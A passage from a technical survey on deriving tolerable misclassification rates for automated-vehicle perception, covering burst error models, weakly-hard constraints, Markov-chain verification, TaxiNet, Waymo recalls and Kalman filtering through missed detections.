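Merging classes can also hide a fault that appears only over several frames. Two classes are safe to merge only if both the planner and the predictor treat them alike. A car must give way to both pedestrians and cyclists, but they move differently, and a predictor may rely on the label. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles using Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022), the Uber software could not predict the path of the pedestrian in Tempe because it kept reclassifying her.

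### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Sorting confusions into harmful and harmless ignores how harmful each one is. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed a graded alternative in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the objects marked by human annotators and once with the objects found by the detector. Each time, the planner produces a probability distribution over the car's positions in the next few seconds. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path should change the distribution much more than missing a parked car behind a wall, which should barely change it.

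Flaws in the planner distort the weights. For example, a planner that ignored pedestrians would give a missed pedestrian a weight of zero. The score also compares plans at a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the car would have recovered by replanning a few frames later. A tolerable limit is hard to set because a divergence of, say, 0.3 has no obvious meaning in terms of collisions. The score is useful for deciding which errors to fix first, but a list of harmful confusions is easier to defend as a requirement.

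### At what distance

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a classifier should be right about every object within range of the lidar (the laser scanner), or about every object at least a certain number of pixels across. The choice can matter most for children. Suppose a 1.7 m adult appears 28 pixels tall at 60 m, and the requirement covers only people who appear at least 25 pixels tall. The adult is then covered from 68 m away, but a 1.1 m child only from 44 m. At 44 m, the car has 29 m left before the last safe moment, or 19 frames instead of 30, so a majority vote can tolerate at most 9 errors instead of 14. A requirement stated in metres avoids this, but it is harder to meet because the classifier has to recognise very small images of children.

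Errors still matter after the car starts braking. From 15 m/s the car needs 2 seconds, or 20 frames, to stop, and a miss during that time is dangerous if it makes the car release the brakes. If the car releases them for a single frame when its speed has fallen to 7.5 m/s, it travels 0.75 m too far and reaches the crossing at about 3.4 m/s, or 12 km/h, assuming it began braking at the last safe moment. A full approach can therefore take 50 frames. The car has to find the pedestrian in the first 30 and keep believing she is there for the last 20. The two stretches may need different error limits, because sixteen correct frames out of thirty are enough for a majority vote to brake, but a single wrong frame during braking can release the brakes.

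### Frames, objects or encounters

A rate per frame gives the most weight to the longest encounters, which are often the easiest. Suppose the car misses a waiting pedestrian for 25 frames, detects her in the next five, and starts braking at the last safe moment. It brakes for 20 frames and then waits 20 seconds while she crosses, which adds 200 frames with her in plain view. The miss rate for the encounter is 25 out of 250, or 10%. This matches the rate in the confusion matrix, even though the car came within half a second of failing to stop in time.

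Counting objects removes this effect but also counts misses that don't change what the car does. If three people wait at the crossing and the car never detects one of them, it has missed a third of the objects but still stops for the other two. The miss matters only if, for example, the undetected person is the last to leave the road and the car sets off too soon.

Harm happens in encounters, so a safety requirement should count the ones that fail. But encounters are scarce, with only 100 in 3,000 frames of approaches. A count of failures also gives the perception team little to work with, because it doesn't show whether the classifier was wrong often, early or for a long time. The team needs a second requirement, on the sequence of reports within an encounter, and meeting it should guarantee that the first is met.

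### Languages for perception requirements

Plain LTL is awkward for this because its propositions are fixed in advance, and it has no variables to stand for whichever objects appear. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, adds such variables, so a formula can refer to the objects in a video frame, their classes and the classifier's confidence in each, and compare them with those in later frames. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds geometry. An engineer can use it to require that an object's bounding box overlap with its position a few frames earlier, so that objects don't jump across the picture, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. Some of these checks need no ground truth, so an engineer can run them on any recording.

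One of their requirements is that a new object must get a class within a second and then keep it until it disappears. The second half of it is

□ ∀Id₁@x. (C(Id₁) > 0 → □ ∀Id₂. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) → C(Id₂) = C(Id₁)))

C is an object's class, with 0 for "not yet classified". "@x" stores the current frame's number in x, and F is the number of the frame being examined, so F − x is the number of frames in between. The formula means that if an object has a class in some frame, it has the same class in every later frame.

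Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this requirement on six frames, spanning a fifth of a second, from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Object 2 is labeled a pedestrian in the third and fifth frames and a cyclist in the others, so the recording violates the requirement. Some of these changes may not be classifier errors. In the fifth frame, the object's box is half as wide as in the fourth and lies within about ten pixels of where the detector had just placed a separate pedestrian, so the number may have moved to the wrong box. The formula relies on the numbering, so it cannot distinguish a change of class from a mix-up between objects.

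It is also easy to mistranslate English into such formulas. The other half of the published formula, which covers objects still waiting for a class, requires the object to be present in every later frame. Read literally, the formula is violated when an object gets its class in time and then leaves the picture, which the English version allows.

If the requirement is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing it so that the classifier has to be right in at least 4 of 5 frames. For an object known to be a pedestrian, one way to write this in STPL is

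□ ∀Id₁@x. (C(Id₁) ≠ pedestrian → □ ∀Id₂. ((1 ≤ F − x ≤ 4 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) → C(Id₂) = pedestrian))

After any frame with the wrong class, the next four must have the right one. This is the same as requiring at least four of any five consecutive frames to be correct. The KITTI cyclist fails the corresponding test for cyclists because its two "pedestrian" labels are only two frames apart.

If the detector loses the woman at the crossing in some frame, the formula counts no violation, because she has no entry in that frame and so no wrong class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the detector always detects objects. An assessor who has the ground truth can instead list the woman in every frame and record her reported class as "none" when the detector misses her. The same formula then counts misses as well.

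Checking an arbitrary STPL formula against a recording can take an impractical amount of computation, but both formulas here belong to a restricted class that a program can check in polynomial time.

### Weakly-hard constraints

"At most one error in any five frames" is an example of what real-time engineers call a weakly-hard constraint. It comes from scheduling, where a processor has to finish a stream of jobs on time. A hard deadline permits no late jobs, and a soft one tolerates lateness without any firm limit. But a program that adjusts a motor a hundred times a second can usually skip one adjustment and can't skip twenty in a row, which neither kind of deadline captures. In 1995 Moncef Hamdaoui and Parameswaran Ramanathan proposed the (m,k)-firm deadline, under which at least m of any k consecutive jobs must finish on time. Guillem Bernat, Alan Burns and Albert Llamosí generalised the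 idea in 2001 and named it "weakly hard". Their version includes limits on consecutive failures as well as on the total in a window. (The notation is a trap. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan's m counts successes, while the m in an error budget counts failures, so "4 of 5 correct" is (4,5)-firm but has m = 1 and k = 5.)

The robustness budget from Rakow's framework and the relaxed perception requirement also have this form. But a scheduler can enforce its constraint, because it can detect that a job is late and give the next one priority. A car usually can't detect that its classifier was wrong, and an error in one frame doesn't make the classifier more likely to be right in the next. A weakly-hard constraint on perception is therefore something to test for or to assume in a proof.

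This assumption guarantees a correct majority vote. Thirty frames contain six separate blocks of five, so a classifier that is right in at least 4 of any 5 consecutive frames makes at most 6 errors in an encounter, and a majority vote tolerates 14. Being right in at least 3 of any 5 would also be enough, since that allows at most 12 errors. A classifier that missed the pedestrian in every fifth frame would have a miss rate of 20%, but the car would still stop for her every time.

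The "4 of 5" constraint can be too strict as a pass-or-fail test. A much better classifier, with a 5% miss rate and independent errors, would still fail it in about 20% of encounters because some five frames would contain two or more misses. These failures would nearly always involve no danger. A practical requirement needs a larger m, or a stated share of encounters in which the constraint has to hold.

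### Why a rate alone is not a requirement

Suppose the specification says only that the classifier may miss a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of missing her in all 30 frames is 0.05 multiplied by itself 30 times:

0.05³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹

But the causes of a miss, such as glare or an unusual posture, tend to last more than a tenth of a second. The result is an error burst, a run of consecutive frames with the same error. In a simple model of bursts, the chance that the classifier misses the pedestrian in one frame depends only on whether it missed her in the previous one. Edgar Gilbert used a similar model in 1960 for noise on communication lines.

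Let the probability that a miss follows a miss be 0.9. A burst then lasts on average

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 frames

For the overall miss rate to stay at 5%, bursts have to begin as often as they end. If b is the probability that a miss follows a detection, this means

0.95 × b = 0.05 × 0.1

so b is about 0.0053, and a burst begins after roughly one in 190 of the frames in which the classifier detects her. To miss her throughout the encounter, the classifier has to miss her in the first frame, with probability 0.05, and the burst then has to continue 29 times:

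0.05 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05 × 0.047 ≈ 0.0024

That is about one encounter in 425. The miss rate is 5% in both calculations, but the answers differ by a factor of more than 10³⁶. Other burst lengths give results in between, or worse:

| Average length of a burst | Probability of missing her in all 30 frames |
|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent errors) | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 2 frames | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 frames | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
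| 10 frames | 0.0024 |
| 30 frames | 0.019 |
| The whole encounter | 0.05 |

A majority vote fails more often, because it fails after 15 misses rather than 30. That happens in about 2 encounters in a trillion if errors are independent, but in about 3 in 100 if they come in bursts averaging 10 frames. So a classifier with a 5% miss rate can be far more dangerous than the one that misses every fifth frame.

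The burst model assumes that a burst is equally likely to end at every frame, however long it has lasted. But when a parked van hides a pedestrian, the length of the burst depends on the positions and motion of the pedestrian and the sensor. Engineers therefore have to check the model's distribution of burst lengths against recordings, especially the frequency of very long bursts.

A usable requirement for the crossing might read: "In at least a share s of approaches at 15 m/s to a crossing where someone is waiting, the perception software fails to report a pedestrian in at most 14 of the 30 frames between 60 m and 15 m." This specifies the error, the distance and the unit of counting, and limits how many errors may cluster in one approach. The value of s must be based on how much harm the operator and regulator will accept.

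### The same error in many cars

Errors also cluster across a fleet, because all the cars run the same software. For example, on December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup that was being towed at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car made the same mistake and struck the same pickup. The speeds relative to the pickup were low and nobody was hurt. In its filing with NHTSA, which covered 444 vehicles, Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare. That may be true, but the rarity did not make a second collision any less likely once the pickup was on the second car's road.

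The pickup also shows the limits of counting misclassifications. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the cars' wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Both cars may well have classified the pickup correctly as a vehicle, in which case a confusion matrix would contain no error. The errors that count therefore have to include wrong positions and predictions if they can change the plan.

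According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo cars collided with chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributed these collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, so not all of them should be counted as perception errors.

The freeway cases of 2026 were more concentrated. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists five events on April 19 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software in June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, but Waymo took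 its whole fleet off the freeways.

An average over all the fleet's freeway trips would hide this pattern. Seven entries in one day could be seven unrelated failures or one failure that seven cars shared. A better classifier reduces both, but only shared warnings can stop a third car from repeating what the first two did. An operator could therefore add a weakly-hard constraint that allows the fleet at most m failures in any k encounters at the same site. To meet this constraint with m = 1, Waymo would have had to detect the first collision with the pickup and warn the second car within a few minutes.

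## Deriving a tolerable misclassification rate from a safety goal

A perception requirement needs numbers, which an engineer can calculate from the safety goal. The forward calculation starts with a confusion matrix and gives the probability that the car meets its goal. The backward calculation starts with the failure probability the operator will accept and gives the confusion matrices that are good enough.

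### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues do the forward calculation with a Markov chain, a graph in which each arrow is labeled with the probability of moving from one state to the next. They hold the true object fixed, such as a pedestrian, and treat perception as a black box that produces one report per step. The controller acts on each report as if it were true. For each state of the car (its position and speed), the algorithm considers every possible report and uses the formula given earlier to add up the confusion-matrix shares of all the reports that lead to the same move.

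A model checker, a program that analyses such graphs, then computes the probability that the car satisfies an LTL goal. Badithela and colleagues used one called Storm and proved that the chain gives the right answer for their definition of the system. Each true class needs its own chain. If the engineer knows how often each class occurs, averaging the chains' results, weighted by those frequencies, gives the overall probability.

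Suppose the car at the crossing brakes at the first report of a pedestrian and keeps braking. The chain needs a "still driving" state for each of the 30 frames and one "braking" state. With the 10% miss rate from the invented confusion matrix, each "still driving" state leads to the next with probability 0.1 and to "braking" with probability 0.9. The car fails only if it misses the pedestrian in all 30 frames, which has probability 10⁻³⁰, the same as in the direct calculation earlier.

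A majority vote needs more states, because the car has to keep a count of its detections so far. A Markov chain has no memory apart from its current state, so the engineer has to include that count in the state.

### The car that has to brake at every step

In Badithela and colleagues' example, the road has 65 cells, a pedestrian stands beside cell 57, and the car must stop in cell 56. At speed v the car moves v cells per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If the classifier reports "pedestrian", the controller aims to stop the car in cell 56. If it reports "other object", the car slows to a speed of 1, and if it reports "nothing", the car speeds up to its maximum. The classifier is poor. In 15 cases with a pedestrian, it reports "pedestrian" in 10, "other object" in 2 and "nothing" in 3.

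Consider a car that starts in cell 1 at its top speed of 10. If it slows down at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56, so it can't afford a single step without braking. For the first nine steps both "pedestrian" and "other object" make it slow down, and together they have a probability of 12/15. At the tenth step, only "pedestrian" brings it from a speed of 1 to a stop. The probability of success is

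(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints this as 0.895, which can't be right. Its own plots show that cars with a top speed of 1 do best, and such a car stops only if its last report is correct, which has a probability of 10/15, or about 0.67.

The calculation shows that whether a confusion is harmful depends on the state in which it occurs. Mistaking the pedestrian for another object doesn't matter for the first nine steps, but at the tenth it makes the car drive past her. An engineer who merges the two classes for the whole approach would therefore get a wrong answer.

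The slow car's 67% is also low because the car bases its final decision on only the last of the 55 reports it receives on the way. If errors are independent, a majority vote over all 55 would be right more than 99% of the time.

Badithela and colleagues then vary the classifier's precision (the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct) and recall (the share of pedestrians it reports). Raising one usually lowers the other, and developers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. In the example, higher recall with lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to drive on when there is none. The specification requires the car to do both, so maximising either precision or recall alone can't satisfy it.

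Precision is awkward to use in a requirement because, like the overall misclassification rate, it depends on how many empty frames the test set contains. In the invented matrix, precision is 90%, but with 100,000 empty frames instead of 10,000 it would be 47%.

The environment in this method is static, so the pedestrian can't arrive, leave or react to the car. Badithela and colleagues left such cases to future work, along with characterising the confusion matrices that best satisfy a given goal.

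### An aeroplane on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the forward calculation to a real neural network. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet looks at a picture of a taxiway and estimates how far the aeroplane is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The goals are to stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the network's estimates into five positions and three headings, and measured confusion matrices on 11,108 images. These are the results for heading:

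| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network classifies the heading correctly in 70% of the images. The 10.7% in the bottom row is probably the most dangerous entry. If the aeroplane is heading right and the network classifies it as on the centre line and heading left, the controller steers further right, which the model treats as exceeding the 35° limit.

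To reduce such errors, the researchers added a run-time guard that rejects an image if it produces certain patterns in the network's internal values. On a separate set of 5,554 images, these patterns had appeared only when an estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5°. After each rejection the camera takes another image, and after ten in a row the system aborts. The guard passed 9,125 (82%) of the 11,108 images. The network got the heading right on 76% of these, and its accuracy on position rose from 62% to 66%.

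Comparing the two heading matrices shows that the guard removed 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings, about a third. It also removed 840 correct ones, though some of these may have been more than 5° off or paired with a wrong position.

Model checking showed that the guard lowered the probability of violating either goal. Over two steps, the risk can be calculated by hand from the published figures. An aeroplane that starts on the centre line and heading straight has about a 1.0% chance of exceeding the heading limit without the guard and about a 0.4% chance with it. The guard raises average accuracy by six percentage points but more than halves this risk, mainly because it cuts the rate of dangerous misclassifications from 10.7% to 4.8%.

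Whatever made the guard reject the first picture would often make it reject the other nine too, because all ten would come from nearly the same place in the same light. The chance of aborting is therefore higher than 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, which is the probability of ten rejections in a row if rejections are independent.

All these results treat the confusion matrix as exact, although it is estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of violating each goal. The calculation without intervals covers 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The one with intervals reached only four steps within a two-hour limit, and only by leaving out every confusion that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could compare, leaving these out hardly changed the interval. Treating such confusions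 as impossible is still unwise when the safety budget is small. The network never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but a network that made this mistake in 0.14% of cases would also show no such errors in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

### Replacing single figures with intervals

A pedestrian is harder to detect at 60 m than at 20 m, so one confusion matrix for the whole approach is a crude summary. In 2023 Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray proposed object detection metrics that model perception as a distance-dependent confusion matrix, according to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A classifier at the crossing might miss 40% of pedestrians in the first ten frames, 10% in the next ten and 2% in the last ten. The chain then uses a different miss rate for each stretch.

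Cleaveland and colleagues object that this approach ignores two uncertainties. The miss rate for each stretch comes from limited data, so the true rate may be higher. The rate also changes within a stretch, so that even a perfect average would be too optimistic at the far end. They replace each probability with an interval that allows for both:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. To be 95% confident in the whole model, divide the 5% by the number of bins and use the result as the permitted chance of error for each.
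3. Fit a smooth curve to the detection rate over all distances, see how much it changes across each bin, and widen the interval by that amount in both directions.

Suppose there are three bins and the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in the middle one. With the stricter confidence level, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 12.5%. If the fitted curve changes by three percentage points across the bin, the interval becomes 5% to 15.5%. The model checker then searches for the worst outcome possible with probabilities within the intervals.

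Narrow bins contain little data, which makes the confidence intervals wide, but the detection rate varies more within wide bins, so the third step has to add more.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. A car had to brake for a stationary red Toyota Prius, which it detected with YOLO11, a widely used neural network. They drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and built the interval model from the 181,000 images they collected. To measure the true risk, they ran 500 braking tests from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of a crash was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

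The full method's intervals contained this range at every bin width tested. Without the widening in the third step, the method worked only for narrow bins. The estimates based on single figures, as in the 2023 metrics, never contained the true value.

This is good evidence that single figures can mislead, even with 181,000 images, but weaker evidence that intervals can support a demanding safety goal, because the test concerned a car that crashes two times out of three. In a companion experiment with artificial data, the bounds also became very loose for wide bins. The mathematical guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much the detection rate varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests, and leave the theory for later work.

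### Running the calculation backwards

Suppose the operator accepts one failure to stop in a million approaches to an occupied crossing. Whether this is strict enough depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 cars each make 20 such approaches a day, one of them fails to stop about every 50 days. This limit also has to cover failures from other causes, such as bad predictions and worn brakes, but for simplicity we allocate all of it to perception errors here.

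If a single detection is enough to make the car brake and errors in different frames are independent, the car fails only when it misses the pedestrian in all 30 frames. With a miss rate of q per frame, the requirement is

q³⁰ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so q ≤ 10^(−6/30) ≈ 0.63

The classifier could miss the pedestrian in 63% of frames and still meet the budget. The permitted miss rate depends on speed, because a faster car covers more ground per frame and needs more room to stop. At 20 m/s, the car has 16 frames in which to detect the pedestrian, and the permitted miss rate is 42%. At 10 m/s, it has 53 frames, and the permitted rate is 77%.

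False alarms need a limit too. Suppose the operator accepts unnecessary braking on 1% of approaches to an empty crossing. If a single false alarm triggers the brakes, the false-alarm rate f has to satisfy

1 − (1 − f)³⁰ ≤ 0.01, so f ≤ 0.00034

or about one frame in 3,000. The invented classifier, with its 1% false-alarm rate, is far from meeting this, although its 10% miss rate is much better than necessary. A car that waits for more detections before braking can tolerate more false alarms and fewer misses:

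| Detections needed before braking | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 52% | 1.5% |
| 16 (a majority of the 30 frames) | 13% | 31% |

In each row, a confusion matrix is acceptable if both its rates are below the limits. The invented classifier fails to meet the limits in the top row but meets those in the other two. This cannot be determined from its overall misclassification rate of 1.8%. A specification that gives a tolerable error rate must therefore also state the rule for forming beliefs that goes with it.

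The rule can make far more difference than the table suggests. A car that waits until the last safe moment and then brakes only in frames that report a pedestrian cannot miss a single detection, like the car that has to slow down at every step. It needs 20 correct reports in a row, and the highest miss rate it can tolerate is 1 in 20 million.

Since the rule matters so much, it makes sense to calculate it too. DeepDECS, a method the TaxiNet study builds on, does this for controllers. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes it as combining neural network verification and uncertainty measurement with the automatic construction of a controller from a Markov model. At the crossing, this kind of search would take the classifier's confusion matrix as given and look for a braking rule that meets both budgets. For the invented classifier, it could return "brake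 after three detections". DeepDECS doesn't calculate confidence intervals, as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, so a rule that only just meets the budget in the calculation might not meet it in practice.

Another option is to keep the classifier and the rule but restrict where the car may rely on them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate which starting conditions keep the probability of failure below a given limit. In the crossing example, if one detection suffices and the miss rate is 10%, the car needs six frames to meet the budget of 10⁻⁶, so it can approach at 15 m/s wherever pedestrians are visible from at least 24 m away. With a miss rate of 60%, it needs 28 frames and a clear view from 57 m.

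### When no formula is available

The crossing has a simple formula because only the number of detections matters. A real car's failure probability depends on its planner, its dynamics and the other road users, and simulation is often the only way to estimate it. Simulating every combination of miss rate and false-alarm rate on a grid takes a great many runs when the allowed failure rate is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure at a single grid point, and a 20-by-20 grid has 400 points.

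*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) proposes a more efficient search. Given a failure threshold and a simulator of the complete system, it estimates which combinations of perception performance are safe. A statistical model (a Gaussian process) predicts the failure probability at combinations that haven't yet been simulated. The search can then use most of its simulator runs where they are most informative, instead of dividing them equally over the grid.

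*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) addresses failures that ordinary simulation almost never produces, such as those that occur only after a car misses a pedestrian many times in a row. Its method trains a perception error model to predict, from scene features such as distance, how accurate the real perception system would be. It then samples adaptively so that dangerous sequences come up more often. In an automated braking scenario in CARLA, this gave accurate estimates of how perception errors affect safety, provided the training images were representative and the features described the scene well enough.

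Error models can also cover mistakes that a confusion matrix leaves out, such as the orientation error involving the pickup that two Waymo cars hit. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to data from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and from the open-source driving software Apollo. They then replaced the sensors in a simulator with these models and compared cars that used cameras, lidar or both. The tests exposed limitations in current perception metrics, which is another reason to set the requirement from simulated drives rather than from a score on recorded images.

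### Requirements that need no error rates

An engineer can also work out which sequences of reports keep the system safe, and estimate their probability later. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automate this step for a simplified version of the taxiing system. They first check that the controller is safe when every report is correct, which reveals faults unrelated to perception. Then they allow the reports to be arbitrarily wrong, find every way the aeroplane can violate its goals, and trace each violation back to the report that made it unavoidable. Forbidding only those reports gives the weakest assumption, meaning the least that perception must get right.

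The result is a small state machine. With three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and the aeroplane has 99 states, while an assumption about the reports alone has 7. With 101 positions, they have 92,709 and 301 states, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

A fuller version of the assumption, which also refers to the true state, yields rules for individual images. For example, if the aeroplane is to the right of the line and heading right, three of the nine possible reports are safe. One is correct, and the other two, "on the line, heading right" and "right of the line, heading straight", are wrong but still make the controller turn left. The algorithm produces this list of harmless confusions, which an engineer would otherwise have to draw up by hand, and can produce it again whenever the controller changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner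 uses such rules to help write requirements for the network.

For the car that brakes at the first detection, the weakest assumption is that it detects the pedestrian in at least one of the 30 frames, which gives an error budget of 29 misses. For the car that uses a majority vote, the weakest assumption is that it detects the pedestrian in at least 16 frames, which gives a budget of 14 misses. A confusion matrix is acceptable if the corresponding assumption holds with high enough probability under its error rates.

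Nobody can prove that a large neural network will satisfy an assumption like this on every possible image. The researchers suggest checking the assumption while the system runs, and aborting when the reports break it. They confirmed that, in the model, the aeroplane then never violates its goals. But the probability that it has to abort at some point approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

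### How far the answer depends on independence

The 63% limit on misses is suspect because it barely changes with the safety goal. If the operator makes the budget a hundred times stricter, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, the limit falls only to 54%. It changes so little because the calculation multiplies 30 probabilities that are assumed to be independent.

If misses come in bursts averaging 10 frames, as in the earlier burst model, the highest tolerable miss rate for the original budget is 0.002%. That is about 30,000 times lower than 63%, for the same car, rule and goal. If a miss always lasts for the whole encounter, the limit equals the budget, one in a million.

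The Markov chains in these studies make the same assumption less visibly. Once the state of the car is fixed, each new report is drawn from the confusion matrix independently of the previous report. An engineer can relax this assumption by adding the previous report to the state, as in the burst model, and measuring separate confusion matrices for frames that follow a miss and frames that follow a detection. The chain still can't reproduce a classifier that never detects a particular person, unless the state also records that the classifier can't detect her.

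### When conditions change

Păsăreanu and colleagues state openly that their TaxiNet analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images. Watson and colleagues tested what happens when the light changes. They split the data into bright and dark images, and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright ones and 54% of the dark ones. Then they calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aeroplane that is at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and heading straight:

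| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| All images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. It applies to an aeroplane for which the light changes at random at every step, which does not happen on a real day.

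The same thing happens at the crossing. Suppose one approach in 20 is into low sun, where the classifier misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames, and that it misses her in only 0.5% of frames otherwise. The average miss rate is about 5%, far below the limit of 63%. But even if errors are independent within each approach, the car fails to stop in

0.05 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.002

of all approaches, or one in 500. That exceeds the budget by a factor of about 2,000. A classifier that misses 60% of frames in every approach, whatever the light, would stay within it. To meet the budget with the first classifier, the team has to bring the miss rate in low sun below 70%, and improving it in good light achieves nothing. So the requirement should give a limit for each condition, and the engineer should derive it from the share of approaches that take place in that condition.

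Watson and colleagues also provide a way to combine conditions without analysing every possible order. For each condition they calculate a summary, which gives the probability of failure and of each final position for every starting position. Multiplying the summaries gives the result for any given sequence. If the order is unknown, they look for a condition on the starting position that still holds after any stretch and keeps the probability of failure in each stretch below some ε. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most

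1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The bound holds for every order but can be too loose to be useful. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, so the bound after five stretches is 84%. In a second study, with a simulated model racing car, the worst-case probability of failure was 34% over four left turns and 7% over four right turns. The researchers say such a car might be fit for a clockwise track but not a counterclockwise one. They also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the models are so coarse.

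The team has to choose the conditions in advance. If it splits its data into bright and dark but the errors come from wet tarmac, each matrix still averages over wet and dry and misleads in the same way as before. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* adds that methods like this one lack finite-sample guarantees, meaning they don't account for the chance that a limited data set has produced a misleading matrix. Splitting the data increases that chance, because each matrix is then based on fewer images.

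### Whether the data are representative

A confusion matrix is only as reliable as the match between the test images and what the system will see. Of the 11,108 TaxiNet images, 4,084 show the aeroplane on the centre line, and the network places it correctly in 84% of them. Only 398 show it far to the left, in the last zone before it leaves the taxiway, and the network is right in 25% of those. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the difference to training mainly on runs that follow the line. The network is least accurate when the aeroplane has drifted to the edge, where accuracy matters most and the engineer has the least data to measure it.

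Detection rates measured in one kind of driving may also not hold in another. Cleaveland and colleagues measured them at a steady 6 m/s and applied them to a car braking from 20 m/s, assuming that detection depends only on distance. This worked in the simulator. On a real road, a braking car pitches forward and its camera points lower, so the detector may behave differently when the car must keep braking.

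A large set of images can contain much less information than its size suggests. The 181,000 images of the Prius came from 500 runs, or about 360 per run, and consecutive images in a run look almost the same. The formula for the confidence intervals treats the images as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. At the crossing, if whatever causes a miss tends to last for the whole approach, 3,000 frames from 100 approaches are closer to 100 independent observations than to 3,000.

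## Checking that estimation and control survive missed detections

In the calculations so far, the car gets no information from a missed frame. But if the car has already detected the pedestrian, its tracker can predict where she is until the classifier detects her again. These predictions get worse with every missed frame, so the engineer has to check that the estimation error stays small enough and that the controller tolerates the error that remains.

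### Predicting through missed frames

The usual tool is the Kalman filter. For each object it stores an estimated state x, such as a position and a velocity, and a covariance matrix V, which describes the uncertainty of the estimate. It repeats two steps in every frame:

1. Predict: x becomes Ax, and V becomes AVAᵀ + Q. The matrix A describes how the object normally moves, and Q is the uncertainty that its unpredictable movements add.
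2. Correct: if the classifier detects the object, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement and reduces V.

After a missed detection, the filter skips the measurement update. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) derived this rule by treating a missing observation as one with infinite noise. They showed that no other estimator has a smaller error variance, given the same observations.

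Suppose that when the car last detects the pedestrian, the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.1 m for her position and 0.3 m/s for her speed. Suppose also that her speed typically changes by 0.5 m/s over a second in ways the car can't predict. After t seconds of misses, the variance of her position is

0.1² + (0.3t)² + 0.5²t³/3

| Missed frames | Standard deviation of position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m |
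| 5 | 0.21 m |
| 10 | 0.43 m |
| 20 | 1.02 m |
| 30 | 1.75 m |

After 30 missed frames, the car may estimate that she is 1 m back from the kerb when she is already in the road.

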